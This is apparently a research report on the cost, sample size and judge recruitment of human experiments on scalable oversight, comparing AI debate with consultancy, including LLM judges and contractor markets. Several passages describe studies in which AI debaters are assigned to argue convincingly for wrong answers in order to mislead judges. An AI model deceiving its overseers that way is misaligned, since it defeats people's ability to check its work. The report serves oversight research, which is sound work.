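Small studies also tend to overestimate effects. With 154 and 96 judgements, the observed gap has to be about 10 points to be significant. If the true gap were five points, the study could reach significance only by overestimating it. Naqvi and colleagues therefore advise treating published effects as upper bounds and planning around the lower end of the confidence interval. For the NYU comparison, that interval runs from about zero to 21 points, so its lower end is too close to zero to plan around. A team would do better to choose the smallest gap that would change anyone's choice of protocol, and plan to detect that.

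A conventional "medium" effect is a poor substitute for that decision. Carro and colleagues assumed one when they calculated that they needed at least 200 participants across ten groups to test whether a protocol's effect depended on judges' prior beliefs. In a comparison of two protocols, a medium effect on their scale would be a gap of about 25 points when accuracy is near 50%. The gap between their debate judges (92 people) and consultancy judges (80 people) was nine points. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take about 500 people in each group.

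### Why repeated judgements count for less

The formula assumes that every judgement is independent, as if a different person had made each one. In practice, a careful reader tends to be right again and again, so the tenth judgement from the same person reveals less than the first judgement from somebody new. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

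Here *m* is the number of judgements per judge, and *ρ* measures how similar each judge's results are to one another. *ρ* is 0 if knowing who judged doesn't help predict whether the answer was right, and 1 if each judge is either always right or always wrong. The team multiplies the original sample size by the design effect.

If each judge makes 20 judgements under one protocol and *ρ* is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. With this correction, the team needs 502 judgements per protocol instead of 257, and 26 judges instead of 13.

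Collecting more judgements from each judge can't make up for having too few judges. However many judgements one person makes, together they give no more information than 1/*ρ* independent judgements, which is 20 in this example. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which all the patients at a clinic are identical and there is no point in measuring more than one.

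*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values of *ρ* between 0 and 0.20. The differences between judges in the NYU study imply roughly 0.02 for human debates, 0.09 for human consultancies and 0.3 for consultancies with GPT-4. Nineteen people are too few for precise estimates, but going by the last figure, some people seem to have been much better than others at questioning an AI. With a *ρ* of 0.3 and 20 judgements per judge, the design effect would be 6.7.

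Ignoring this problem can make a study look far stronger than it is. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used real ratings of social media comments to simulate a comparison between two models, one of which had some of its answers scrambled. The comments came in batches of 20, and the same group of people had rated every comment in a batch. The simulation needed 500 ratings to show which model was more accurate when it ignored the batches, and 2,500 when it kept them together.

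### When every judge sees every protocol

A team can avoid much of the problem by having each judge work under both protocols. A strong judge then raises both protocols' scores, so general skill largely cancels out of the comparison. With *ρ* at 0.05, 13 judges would be enough if each made 20 judgements under each protocol, for a total of 520 judgements. If each judge worked under only one protocol, the team would need 52 judges and 1,040 judgements.

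Having each judge use both protocols doesn't remove all the effects of differences between judges, because some people do especially badly with one protocol. In the statistical model that Michael and colleagues fitted, more than half of the variation between judges in human consultancy was specific to consultancy. The order of the protocols also matters because judges learn as they go, so half of them should start with debate and half with consultancy, or each judge should alternate.

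Carro and colleagues got a similar benefit within a single protocol by having their 92 debate judges answer the same question before and after reading a debate. Nineteen changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, which raised accuracy by 16 percentage points. Detecting a gain of that size takes about 70 people if everyone answers twice, but about 290 if one group answers before the debate and another after it. This comparison shows only that judges improved, not that debate is better than consultancy.

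### Why the number of questions matters

Like judgements by the same judge, judgements on the same question are correlated. A hard question is hard for most people, and a poor debate affects everyone who reads it. If a team spreads 257 judgements over ten questions, each question gets about 26. With a *ρ* of 0.1 for questions, the design effect is about 3.5, and the 257 judgements are worth only 74 independent ones. Spread over 100 questions, they are worth about 222.

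Using every question under both protocols cancels out much of the difference in difficulty between questions. But it doesn't help if one debater missed the best evidence, because that affects only the debate. Generating several debates on each question or using more questions would help.

In the NYU study, the choice of question seems to have had little effect on the results. If it had mattered much, results on the same question would have varied less than results overall. For human debates, the variance was 0.15 within questions and 0.13 overall, and for human consultancies it was 0.21 and 0.20. This is weak evidence because most questions had only one or two sessions. The questions were also all about short stories, and questions in medicine or mathematics could differ from each other much more.

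### A worked budget

If a team wants 514 judgements of 30 minutes each from 26 judges, each judge works for about ten hours, split equally between debate and consultancy. At the rates skilled generalists and specialists charge, the main experiment costs about $5,100 ($20 an hour), $9,000 ($35), $38,600 ($150) or $103,000 ($400).

The other costs depend on assumptions that a team can replace with its own:

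- **Training:** nine hours per judge, as in the study by Khan and colleagues, or 234 hours in total.
- **Pilots:** about 2.5 pilot judgements for each one in the main experiment, also from Khan and colleagues. This adds 637 hours.
- **Losses:** 36% on top of training and the main experiment, because Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people to keep 507. This adds 177 hours if everyone who is lost has been paid in full.
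- **Platform fee:** a third of all pay, which is what Prolific charged the COVID-19 debate study.
- **Staff:** one researcher for 13 weeks, the length of the study by Khan and colleagues. The debate studies don't report what their staff cost, so the $60 an hour used here is a guess.

| Cost | Hours | At $20 | At $35 | At $150 | At $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 257 | $5,140 | $8,995 | $38,550 | $102,800 |
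| Training | 234 | $4,680 | $8,190 | $35,100 | $93,600 |
| Pilots | 637 | $12,740 | $22,295 | $95,550 | $254,800 |
| Losses | 177 | $3,540 | $6,195 | $26,550 | $70,800 |
| Platform fee | – | $8,700 | $15,225 | $65,250 | $174,000 |
| **Total for judges** | **1,305** | **$34,800** | **$60,900** | **$261,000** | **$696,000** |
| Staff | 520 | $31,200 | $31,200 | $31,200 | $31,200 |
| **Total** | – | **$66,000** | **$92,100** | **$292,200** | **$727,200** |

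The total for judges is 6.8 times the cost of the main experiment. Some of the assumptions behind this total are pessimistic. Carro and colleagues removed some people at random to balance their groups, which a team could avoid. Khan and colleagues were developing new protocols, and a team that borrows a tested one should need fewer pilots.

Pilots are the largest cost and the easiest to reduce. They mostly reveal confusing instructions and badly behaved debaters, which a generalist can notice as well as a specialist. If the team with $150 experts used ten generalists at $35 for the pilots and trained each for nine hours, the total cost of judges would fall from $261,000 to about $167,500. The experts would still need to try a few questions before the main experiment, in case the task is too easy for them.

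Staff time matters more when judges are cheap. If judges are paid $20 an hour, one researcher costs nearly as much as all of them. If the study took a year, as the NYU study nearly did, the researcher would cost about $125,000. A team in this position should be willing to pay judges more if doing so saves several weeks of work.

### What the COVID-19 study paid to find its judges

The screening survey for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* cost $1,973.33 in pay and fees. The researchers wanted equal numbers of judges with mainstream and sceptical views about COVID-19. They defined sceptics as people who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

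| Stage | People left | Survey cost per person left |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 650 | $3.04 |
| Gave clear, consistent answers and kept the group demographically balanced | 158 | $12.49 |
| Took enough time and gave thorough answers | 68 | $29.02 |
| Chosen for the debates after judging consultancies | 51 | $38.69 |

At the same rates of pay and fees, the judging itself would have cost about $3,500 more, bringing the total to about $5,500.

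These judges were cheap to find because strong opinions about COVID-19 are common. If only one survey participant in 100 had the right expertise, a $3.04 survey would cost $304 per suitable person, not including the cost of checking that they were telling the truth.

The selection also affected the comparison between protocols. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, based on how thoughtfully they had engaged and how well they had explained their reasoning. This selection and the extra practice could explain some of debate's 10-point lead in final accuracy, although accuracy at the start of the sessions was only slightly higher for debate (63.2% against 61.4%). Inviting all 68 back, or mixing the two protocols from the start, would have avoided the problem.

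The sample was about the right size to detect the gap between 70.1% and 60.0%, which takes 346 independent judgements under each protocol. Each protocol had 448 sessions, with an average of 8.8 debates or 6.6 consultancies per judge. If *ρ* was 0.05, the debates were equivalent to about 322 independent judgements and the consultancies to about 350.

### When tasks take longer than planned

Sometimes the budget determines the sample size. The mock-jury study *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had a budget of $3,000. The researchers planned to pay 200 people $10 each and set aside about $200 for bonuses. Prolific's fee, a third of those amounts, brought the planned cost to about $2,930.

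Participants took 36% longer than people in the small trial used to plan the study. Their payment was fixed, so they earned less than the intended $15 an hour. If the researchers had paid that rate, each person's payment would have been about $12.08, and the budget would have covered only about 170 people.

Specialists usually charge by the hour, so a research team would pay for the extra time. In the worked budget, the same overrun would add 92 hours to the main experiment, or about $13,700 at $150 an hour before fees. An hourly bill depends on the mean time, which is usually higher than the median because a few people take far longer than everyone else. A team should time its pilot judges on full-length tasks, budget from the mean, and keep some money in reserve.

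The limited sample also restricted what Nguyen and colleagues could learn. They kept 199 people and tested four legal rules that might change how jurors divided the blame. When they combined the rules, verdicts shifted in the victim's favour by 3.9 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), but no single rule had a statistically clear effect. A team with a fixed budget should calculate the smallest gap its sample can detect before it decides how many protocols to compare, because testing two protocols with enough judges is better than testing five with too few.

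### More judges, more questions or more judgements per judge?

The best balance depends on what it costs to bring in a new judge. If training and screening a judge costs *c*, and each judgement costs *k*, the cheapest number of judgements per judge is:

*m* = √[(*c*/*k*) × (1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*]

With nine hours of training, 30 minutes per judgement and a *ρ* of 0.05, the answer is about 18. The cost rises only slowly on either side of that, as these figures for a single protocol show:

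| Judgements per judge | Judges needed | Training hours | Judging hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 257 | 2,313 | 129 | 2,442 |
| 5 | 62 | 558 | 155 | 713 |
| 20 | 26 | 234 | 260 | 494 |
| 60 | 17 | 153 | 510 | 663 |

The formula assumes that each judge works under one protocol. If each judge works under both, differences in general skill cancel out when the protocols are compared, and the team can ask each judge for more judgements. Using 13 specialists instead of 26 in the worked budget would save about $31,800 at $150 an hour, although it's harder to argue that 13 people represent a whole profession.

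Crowdworkers need little training, so it makes sense to recruit many and ask little of each. Each usable judgement in the detective-story study by Liu and colleagues cost between $6.50 and $7.25, including bonuses and a platform fee of a third. No judge contributed twice, so the researchers didn't need to correct for repeated judgements by the same person.

Research on evaluating computer-written text offers conflicting advice about whether to collect several ratings of each text or spread the ratings over more texts. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating many texts once gave more stable results than rating half as many texts twice. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) also advises against collecting several judgements of the same summary. But *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that the common design of three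 workers rating 100 items often has too little statistical power, and recommends more workers per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) suggests that as many as 100 raters per item could help, depending on how researchers measure the result.

Much of this disagreement comes from the studies' different aims. Researchers who want to know how widely people disagree about whether a comment is offensive need many people to rate each comment. An oversight experiment usually has an answer key and measures how often judges are right, so a judgement on a new question is generally more useful than another judgement on an old one. The main exception is a study of group decisions, which needs several judges on every question.

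New questions can be expensive, though, if a specialist has to establish the answers. Suppose a new question costs $450 and a judgement costs $75. With a *ρ* of 0.1 for questions, the same formula gives about seven judgements per question, so 514 judgements would need about 73 questions. Those questions would cost nearly $33,000, which the worked budget leaves out.

Whatever the balance, the judges should share the work evenly. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* points out that statistical power depends on how evenly the work is shared as well as on the number of annotators. Suppose 26 judges make 520 judgements under a single protocol. With a *ρ* of 0.05, these are worth about 267 independent judgements if everyone does 20, but only about 203 if the five most active judges do half the work. Limiting how many questions each person may judge prevents this imbalance and costs nothing.

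## What can AI companies buy that academic groups cannot?

AI companies can hire hundreds of specialists at short notice, including some with very rare knowledge, and let them go when the work is done. They mostly use them to produce training data and benchmarks. Few companies have published experiments in which people judge debates. Yet Mercor, a leading supplier of specialists, pays out enough in one day to cover about 14 such studies, including pilots, platform fees and staff, if each study used 26 judges at $150 an hour.

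### How a contractor pool works

Suppose a developer finds that its new model is weak at chemistry. It describes the tasks it wants done to a data company, which looks for chemists among the vetted freelancers in its standing contractor pool and recruits more if needed. The chemists write questions or grade answers until they finish a batch. The project then pauses while the developer tests whether the data improved the model. The developer may then ask for more of the same, switch to organic chemistry only, or cancel.

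Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of these workers for a feature in The Verge. People who get an offer after Mercor's AI interview sign a contract, agree to a background check and install software that monitors their computer. The interviews cost Mercor very little and it pays contractors nothing while they wait for work, so it can keep far more people available than it needs. One woman received an offer at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes later.

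The pools also reach people a university would struggle to find. *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (Human Resources Director, 2026) mentions Mercor postings for a physicist specialising in general relativity and a physician with experience of primary care in Rwanda.

A pool would speed up an oversight experiment less than these examples suggest. The length of Khan and colleagues' study depended mostly on how quickly the researchers could learn from each pilot, and faster recruitment wouldn't have changed that.

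### How big are the pools?

Three companies illustrate the size of this market:

| Company | People | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | More than 30,000 paid contractors | About $2 billion a year before paying contractors, mid-2026 |
| Surge AI | More than 1 million gig workers and 250 staff | Over $1 billion in 2024 |
| Scale AI | More than 700,000 graduates, by its own count | $870 million in 2024 |

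The revenue figures for Surge AI and Scale AI come from a Reuters report (Vinn and Hu, 2025). Mercor's revenue and Surge AI's headcounts come from Contrary Research, which writes company profiles for investors and relies partly on other people's estimates.

The companies' headcounts measure different things. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, writes of "more than five million experts in our network". The 30,000 whom the company pays would be 0.6% of them. Surge AI's million and Scale AI's 700,000 probably also include many people who rarely work, so none of these totals measures how many cardiologists would be available next week.

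Mercor pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to Human Resources Director, which cites The New York Times. That comes to about $930 a week each, or 17 hours of work at $55 an hour, so most of them probably work part-time, which would suit a judging study.

The payroll also allows a rough estimate of Mercor's markup. If Mercor pays out $4 million every day of the year, contractors receive about $1.46 billion of the $2 billion that clients pay, so clients spend about $1.37 per dollar of wages. If it pays that much only on weekdays, they spend nearly $2. Prolific charges academics $1.33 per dollar of wages. Surge AI is probably more expensive, since Contrary Research puts its prices at 1.5 to 10 times competitors'.

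A university team could, in principle, buy from the same companies. *DOC* had Surge AI build and run an experiment for $1,000 in 2022. But Meta spent $150 million with Surge AI in 2024, and Google's contract grew to more than $100 million a year. A vendor with customers this large has little reason to reserve its best specialists for a $300,000 study, or to spend much time negotiating over one.

Academic groups have a growing alternative in Prolific, where experts now make up 30% of participants, according to PYMNTS. But "expert" can cover a wide range of qualifications, so a team would still need to check that its recruits know the subject of its questions.

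### What companies have used specialists for

OpenAI has published two large benchmarks that depended on professionals. For *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues worked with 262 physicians who between them had practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote criteria for a good response to each of 5,000 medical conversations, such as whether the response told a patient to seek emergency care. A language model then used the criteria to grade other models' responses.

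*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covered 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their work and supplied their own finished documents. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared those documents with AI versions without knowing which was which.

Neither project tested oversight. The GDPval graders judged which of two pieces of work was better, but without an independent answer key, nobody could tell when a polished mistake had misled them. Expert graders agreed with one another only about 71% of the time.

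*HealthBench* came closer in a side experiment that asked physicians to improve AI-written responses. They could improve on responses from September 2024 models, but no longer on those from April 2025 models. This suggests that physicians were becoming less able to improve a model's work by checking it. The experiment doesn't show whether they could spot a dangerous error, or whether debate would have helped them.

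OpenAI's 2024 CriticGPT study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues), did test oversight. Contractors who normally helped train ChatGPT inserted subtle bugs into code it had written, then described each bug as if they had found it during a review. Because the researchers knew where these bugs were, they could check whether a reviewer had caught them. The researchers used these examples, along with contractors' ratings of competing reviews, to train a model to critique code.

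On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred the model's reviews to human ones 63% of the time. People working with the model wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did by itself. The same contractors had produced training data and tested a method of supervision, so the study was also immediately useful to the company.

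This combination helps explain what companies choose to buy. A company will usually get more use out of an hour of a physician's time if the physician writes grading criteria rather than judges a debate experiment, because the criteria can be applied to every new model at little extra cost, while a verdict counts only once.

A tenth of the physicians who worked on *HealthBench* would have been enough for the 26-judge study if nobody dropped out. Each physician would have spent about 43 hours on training, pilots and the main experiment, or about 19 hours if generalists had judged the pilots. Somebody would also have had to write medical questions with reliable answers.

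### What academic groups have to work around

A university team usually starts with a fixed grant and has to fit the experiment to it. Nguyen and colleagues' $3,000 covered 200 mock jurors for less than an hour each. At $150 an hour, the same sum would buy 20 hours of one specialist's time, or 15 if a platform added a fee of one third to the hourly rate.

Payment rules can delay an experiment even when the money is available. In the United States, organisations generally have to report payments to a contractor once they reach $2,000 in a year, which means collecting the person's tax details. A specialist paid $150 an hour for nine hours of training and ten hours of judging earns $2,850, which is above that threshold. A university may also need to approve a data company as a supplier before signing a contract with it. Using a recruitment platform saves researchers some of this work because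 the platform pays participants itself.

Companies also face fewer ethics review requirements than universities. US federal rules on research with human participants mainly cover government-funded studies and trials of drugs and medical devices. A company that pays for its own study of how people judge AI answers can generally start without a committee's approval and change the task within a day. Universities normally require review regardless of who funds the study. Review protects participants, but it makes it harder to schedule specialists who are available only briefly.

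Staff time may be the largest difference. A data company employs people full-time to recruit judges, answer their questions and chase late work. In a university, a doctoral student often does these jobs while also writing the software and analysing the results.

### Is money really the limit?

Cost clearly limits the use of domain experts. With judges at $400 an hour, the study of a 10-point difference would cost about $727,000, which few academic groups could justify for a single experiment. Cost is a much less convincing explanation for the shortage of studies with skilled generalists. Khan and colleagues' judges worked more than a thousand hours at $35 an hour, and many research grants could cover the total of around $35,000 in wages.

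The companies' own record is stronger evidence. Bowman and colleagues worked mainly at Anthropic, with Surge AI supplying the participants, and they still used only ten people. Ten were enough because the study aimed for a quick demonstration that sandwiching was possible, and a larger budget would not have changed that aim.

Companies also have more pressing uses for specialists. Contrary Research reports that Anthropic's leaders discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on simulated environments where AI agents practise tasks. Such spending can improve a product within months. Debate has no comparable place in production, according to *Comprehension Audits*, so a company has less reason to find out how well people judge debates.

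Language models are even cheaper as judges. Google DeepMind's main debate study, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), used weaker models instead of people throughout. DeepMind could presumably have afforded human judges, but using models let the researchers compare several protocols on many kinds of question without recruiting anyone.

It is hard to know how much research with human reviewers AI companies have done. A company may test its reviewers on unreleased models and never publish the results, perhaps because they would reveal a weakness or help a competitor. The small number of published studies is good evidence that companies give publishing them a low priority, but weaker evidence that they don't run them.

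Money may not solve every recruitment problem. METR struggled to find programmers willing to work without AI, although it had also cut their pay.

On balance, a team's budget determines whether it can use specialists and how many it can afford, but it does not explain why so few studies exist. Companies could pay for many more studies but have chosen not to. Academic groups could run more studies with generalists if they had the staff to manage them.

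### Working conditions can spoil the data

The speed of a contractor pool depends on workers having little job security. One worker Dzieza interviewed had been on a project for two days when it stopped without warning, and the company cancelled it a few days later. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project for Meta on which about 5,000 people had been tagging videos for $21 an hour, then invited them to do the same job for $16 an hour.

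Interruptions like these would harm a long judging study. If some of the specialists took other work during a pause of several weeks, the team would have to pay to train replacements. The replacements would have less practice than the other judges, which could affect the results if they were concentrated in one protocol.

Pressure to work faster is a bigger threat to the quality of judgements. A woman who rated Google's AI answers through the contractor GlobalLogic had her time limit cut from 30 minutes to 15, according to *Human Resources Director*. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. A rater who can't finish checking has to rely on how plausible an answer sounds, so an oversight experiment that rushed its raters would make people look easier to fool than they are.

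Monitoring software can miss unpaid work and chatbot use. Some Mercor workers who went over the target time switched the software off and kept working unpaid because they feared losing the job. Their employer's records would understate how long the tasks took. One retail expert, whose target had fallen from eight hours to three and a half, also used the unmonitored time to ask chatbots for help, which the company forbade. A researcher who received her work would have had a misleading record of how long it took and who wrote it.

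Working as an AI trainer can put off the kind of specialists an oversight study would want to keep. Amanda Brown, a biology professor at Tarleton State University in Texas, took work through Mercor and Handshake, a student recruitment company that now supplies AI trainers. She found the pay appealing at first, but *Human Resources Director* reports that the hours grew, deadlines tightened and supervisors' feedback became demoralising.

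Financial need also affects who stays. Futurism, a technology news site, cites a study led by the labour researcher Tim Newman in which about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the previous year, and nearly a quarter relied on public assistance. Many data workers are outside the specialist pools, so the figures may be lower for lawyers and doctors. But a judge who badly needs the next assignment is less likely to report confusing instructions or admit being unsure.

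Workers have taken some of these complaints to court in class actions that accuse Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI of treating people as independent contractors while controlling their work as an employer would. If such a case succeeded, companies might have to provide overtime pay and benefits, which would make expert time more expensive. An academic team that buys from a vendor should ask what the workers receive, whether they are paid for reading instructions, and what happens to them if the project stops early.

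### Confidentiality and leaks

Data companies often don't tell workers which developer they are working for. If workers find out, their contracts can forbid them to tell even colleagues on the same project. This secrecy protects the client's plans, but participants in a university study normally learn who is running it and what it is for, so a university team using a vendor would need an exception.

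Confidentiality also makes studies harder to assess. Readers need to know how researchers chose the judges, what they paid them and how many dropped out, but a vendor may regard some of this as a trade secret. Workers also can't use a confidential project to prove their skill to the next client, so a good judge may have to prove it again to every vendor.

A breach of a pool's data could expose applicants' video interviews and identity checks, along with the client's unpublished questions. If questions for an oversight study leaked onto the internet, later models could learn the answers, and researchers would no longer know whether a judge or debater had already seen the questions.

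Mercor suffered a data breach in March 2026. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) attributes the loss of Meta as a client to the breach in its headline. The breach evidently did not deter investors for long, since they valued the company at $20 billion in November.

Clients can leave a vendor just as quickly when its ownership changes. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI in June 2025 and hired its founder. According to Contrary Research, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI then ended their contracts because a competitor owned almost half of the company. Some of that work may have returned. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) lists OpenAI and Google among the clients of Scale AI's frontier data team.

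Scale AI is moving away from this work. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's applications business is on course to overtake its data business within 18 months. If a research group builds a long study around one vendor, that vendor could lose interest before the study ends. The group should keep its own copies of instructions, training materials and judging records, and get judges' permission to contact them directly if the vendor drops out.

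### What universities can offer instead

Universities have one large pool of their own in their students, although students can't represent practitioners with 20 years' experience.

A university can also employ people who can't join a commercial pool. International students on the usual American student visa may work on campus for up to 20 hours a week in term time, but generally can't take freelance jobs elsewhere. Many doctoral students in technical subjects hold this visa.

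Data companies also value students. Contrary Research puts Handshake's network at 18 million students and alumni, reached through about 1,500 partner universities. A university research group therefore competes with these companies for its own students, but it can offer them a named supervisor, predictable hours and work they can discuss in public.

A company that tests its own oversight method has an interest in a good result and can decide not to publish a bad one. An academic group isn't automatically independent either, because it may need the company's goodwill to get access to its models. But before collecting data, it can preregister the study and insist on the right to publish the results.

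Specialists who dislike training AI to do their jobs might be more willing to help test whether people can supervise it. One film-maker told a colleague that data work felt like being handed a shovel to dig his own grave. Whether such people would accept lower pay for safety research is unknown, but a recruiter could find out cheaply by advertising the same study at two rates.

### How to narrow the gap

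Larger grants would help most with studies that need domain experts. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, which offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million. A £1 million grant would pay for several studies with $150-an-hour specialists. Funders could also pay for a study manager, since a team funded only for judges may not have anyone to recruit them.

Several groups could share a panel. If four teams each train 26 specialists for nine hours at $150 an hour, they spend $140,400 in total. If they train one shared panel of 26 and give it two hours of new instructions for each study, they spend $66,300. They would save this money only if they used similar software and protocols. Adding some newcomers to each study would show whether the results also hold for less practised judges.

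A government institute would be a sensible host for such a panel. It can hold confidential records, pay people throughout the year and give universities access without favouring one developer. Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, have already recruited elite debaters and professional canvassers for research on persuasion. Recruitment and scheduling would be much the same for an oversight experiment.

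Companies could help most quickly by lending researchers some of the experts they already pay. A developer that has physicians writing grading criteria could pay some of them to spend ten more hours judging debates designed by a university team. The agreement would need to let the researchers choose the judges and publish whatever they found, and the physicians would need to know whom they were working for. The company would give up some specialist time that it could have spent on its next model.

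## Can cheaper judges stand in for experts?

Cheaper judges can replace experts for much of an oversight study, but each substitute limits what the study can show. Hiding a text from readers makes them non-experts for free, but it tests only whether debate can supply missing facts. Laypeople who judge technical questions lack the skill itself, though they may not behave like experts supervising something better than themselves. Language models are fast and cheap, but debate often affects them differently from people. These models save the most in pilots, before people judge the finished experiment.

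### Hiding a text from the judge

A team running a debate study on medicine may have to recruit specialists to argue and to establish the right answers, and exclude judges who know too much about the subject. It doesn't have to do any of this if the debate is about a short story hidden from the judges.

Lacking a fact is different from lacking a skill. A doctor who hasn't seen a patient's heart trace lacks a fact, which a debater can supply by describing the trace. A layperson who is looking at the trace but can't read it lacks a skill, so the debater has to explain what the trace means, and the layperson has to decide whether the explanation is sound.

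Debates about hidden stories seem to depend heavily on facts. Khan and colleagues let debaters quote the story and used software to check that the quotations were genuine. They then varied this rule with LLMs in place of human judges. The LLMs judged best when debaters could only quote and worst when they could only argue. Much of the benefit therefore came from finding the right passage, which may not exist in a dispute about a mathematical proof.

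Kenton and colleagues tested debate on several kinds of questions, using only LLM judges. Debate clearly beat unaided answering only on questions where the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Even on those questions, every LLM judge did better when it was given the text.

Hidden texts are still a fair test of one real problem, which is that a supervisor may understand code but have no time to read the million lines an AI system has just written. Results from hidden stories should carry over better to that situation than to supervising a system that understands physics better than any physicist.

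### Asking laypeople technical questions

People who can't program lack the skill to judge code, however much of it they see. They are also cheap to hire, since any pool of generalists contains plenty of them. In 2024, researchers at New York University, some of whom had worked on the earlier debates between people, tried using non-programmers as judges.

Each judge saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output the program would produce. GPT-4 had written the wrong output, which was designed to look plausible. AI systems acted as the debaters and consultants. Judges could search the web, but on average they visited less than one site per session.

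The team hired five non-programmers who had already judged debates for Khan and colleagues. It ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies on just four questions. The first used easy programming problems, with GPT-4 Turbo as the debater. The second used harder problems and Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help if the instructions hinted at lying. The researchers removed those hints and gave the dishonest side a doctored record of the program's steps to argue from, but the dishonest side still made obvious mistakes.

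The researchers then dropped the project in that form. They couldn't get the models to argue well for wrong answers on easy questions, and on hard questions the models made too many mistakes whichever side they defended. Judges did well even in consultancy, where a capable liar should often have fooled them. The experiment was therefore not reproducing the danger it was supposed to study, so the team didn't count the result against debate.

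The problem in both pilots was that the AI systems lied unconvincingly, not that judges were hard to recruit. The judges were experienced and needed little new instruction. At half an hour per session and the $35 an hour that Khan and colleagues had paid, the two pilots together would have cost about $700 in wages. Hiring 100 more judges would only have produced more data on unconvincing lies. Before spending money on judges, a team should check that its AI systems can mislead a few people in consultancy.

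Newer models are better at arguing for falsehoods they are assigned, but their honesty training still interferes. Carro and colleagues had to instruct Claude Opus 4.5 to keep each argument consistent with a broader true or false position, because the two debaters might otherwise have drifted into agreement. Researchers can avoid asking a model to lie by using wrong answers it gives on its own, but an honest mistake may be easier to expose than a deliberate deception.

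Positive results from laypeople are also easier to interpret than negative ones. By the usual logic of sandwiching, if non-programmers succeed, that suggests programmers would too. But if non-programmers fail, programmers might still have succeeded, because they can test an argument in ways a layperson can't. Even a positive result may not carry over to experts, because they may be harder to correct. In Carro and colleagues' debates on science topics, people who began less confident improved by about four points more than confident people, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

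### Using language models as judges

LLM judges let Kenton and colleagues run a study that would have been impractical with people. The study used 128 questions from each of nine sets, including mathematics, logic and science. Four models of different strengths acted as judges, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was the main debater. It took about five million model calls in total.

Having people judge just one debate and one consultancy on each question would take 2,304 judgements, or about $40,000 in wages at half an hour each and $35 an hour. Kenton and colleagues also tested shorter debates, different speaking orders and several ways of instructing the judge. With human judges, most of these tests would have required new people or new questions.

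Debate beat consultancy on every type of question. But when no information was hidden from the judge, debate's effect compared with unaided answering depended on which model was judging, so testing only one judge could have been misleading. Debate helped GPT-3.5, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and lowered the accuracy of both the weakest judge and the strongest, which was the same model as the debaters.

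Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that the lack of human judges limited their study. They suspected that the models judged debates poorly because their training had mostly prepared them to answer questions directly. They suggested comparing the models with people.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also found that the result depended on the judge. One AI solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, a second AI agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the first AI defended its solution without a critic. Scores gave equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge couldn't do well by accepting everything.

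| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic | Right verdicts that the judge had checked for itself, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
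| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In one failure, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong answer when the input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks that included a special case for zero. The program had no such case, but the judge rejected the objection.

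Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal recommend testing both conditions on a small set of questions with known answers before relying on debate for a new kind of task. They also found that later rounds hardly mattered, since judges who saw only the critic's opening message reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time. Shorter transcripts would cut the cost of human judges too, but people may need the later rounds. The single-turn debates that Parrish and colleagues tested in 2022 didn't help their human judges.

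### Where models and people differ

Khan and colleagues used both kinds of judge on debates about hidden stories:

| Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate | Advantage of debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 10 points |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 22 points |

The models ranked the protocols in the right order but more than doubled debate's advantage, from a real gap of 10 points to 22. Detecting a 22-point gap takes only 70 judgements per protocol, while detecting a 10-point gap takes 218. A team that planned its sample size from the models' result and collected 70 human judgements per protocol would have had about a one-in-three chance of a significant result.

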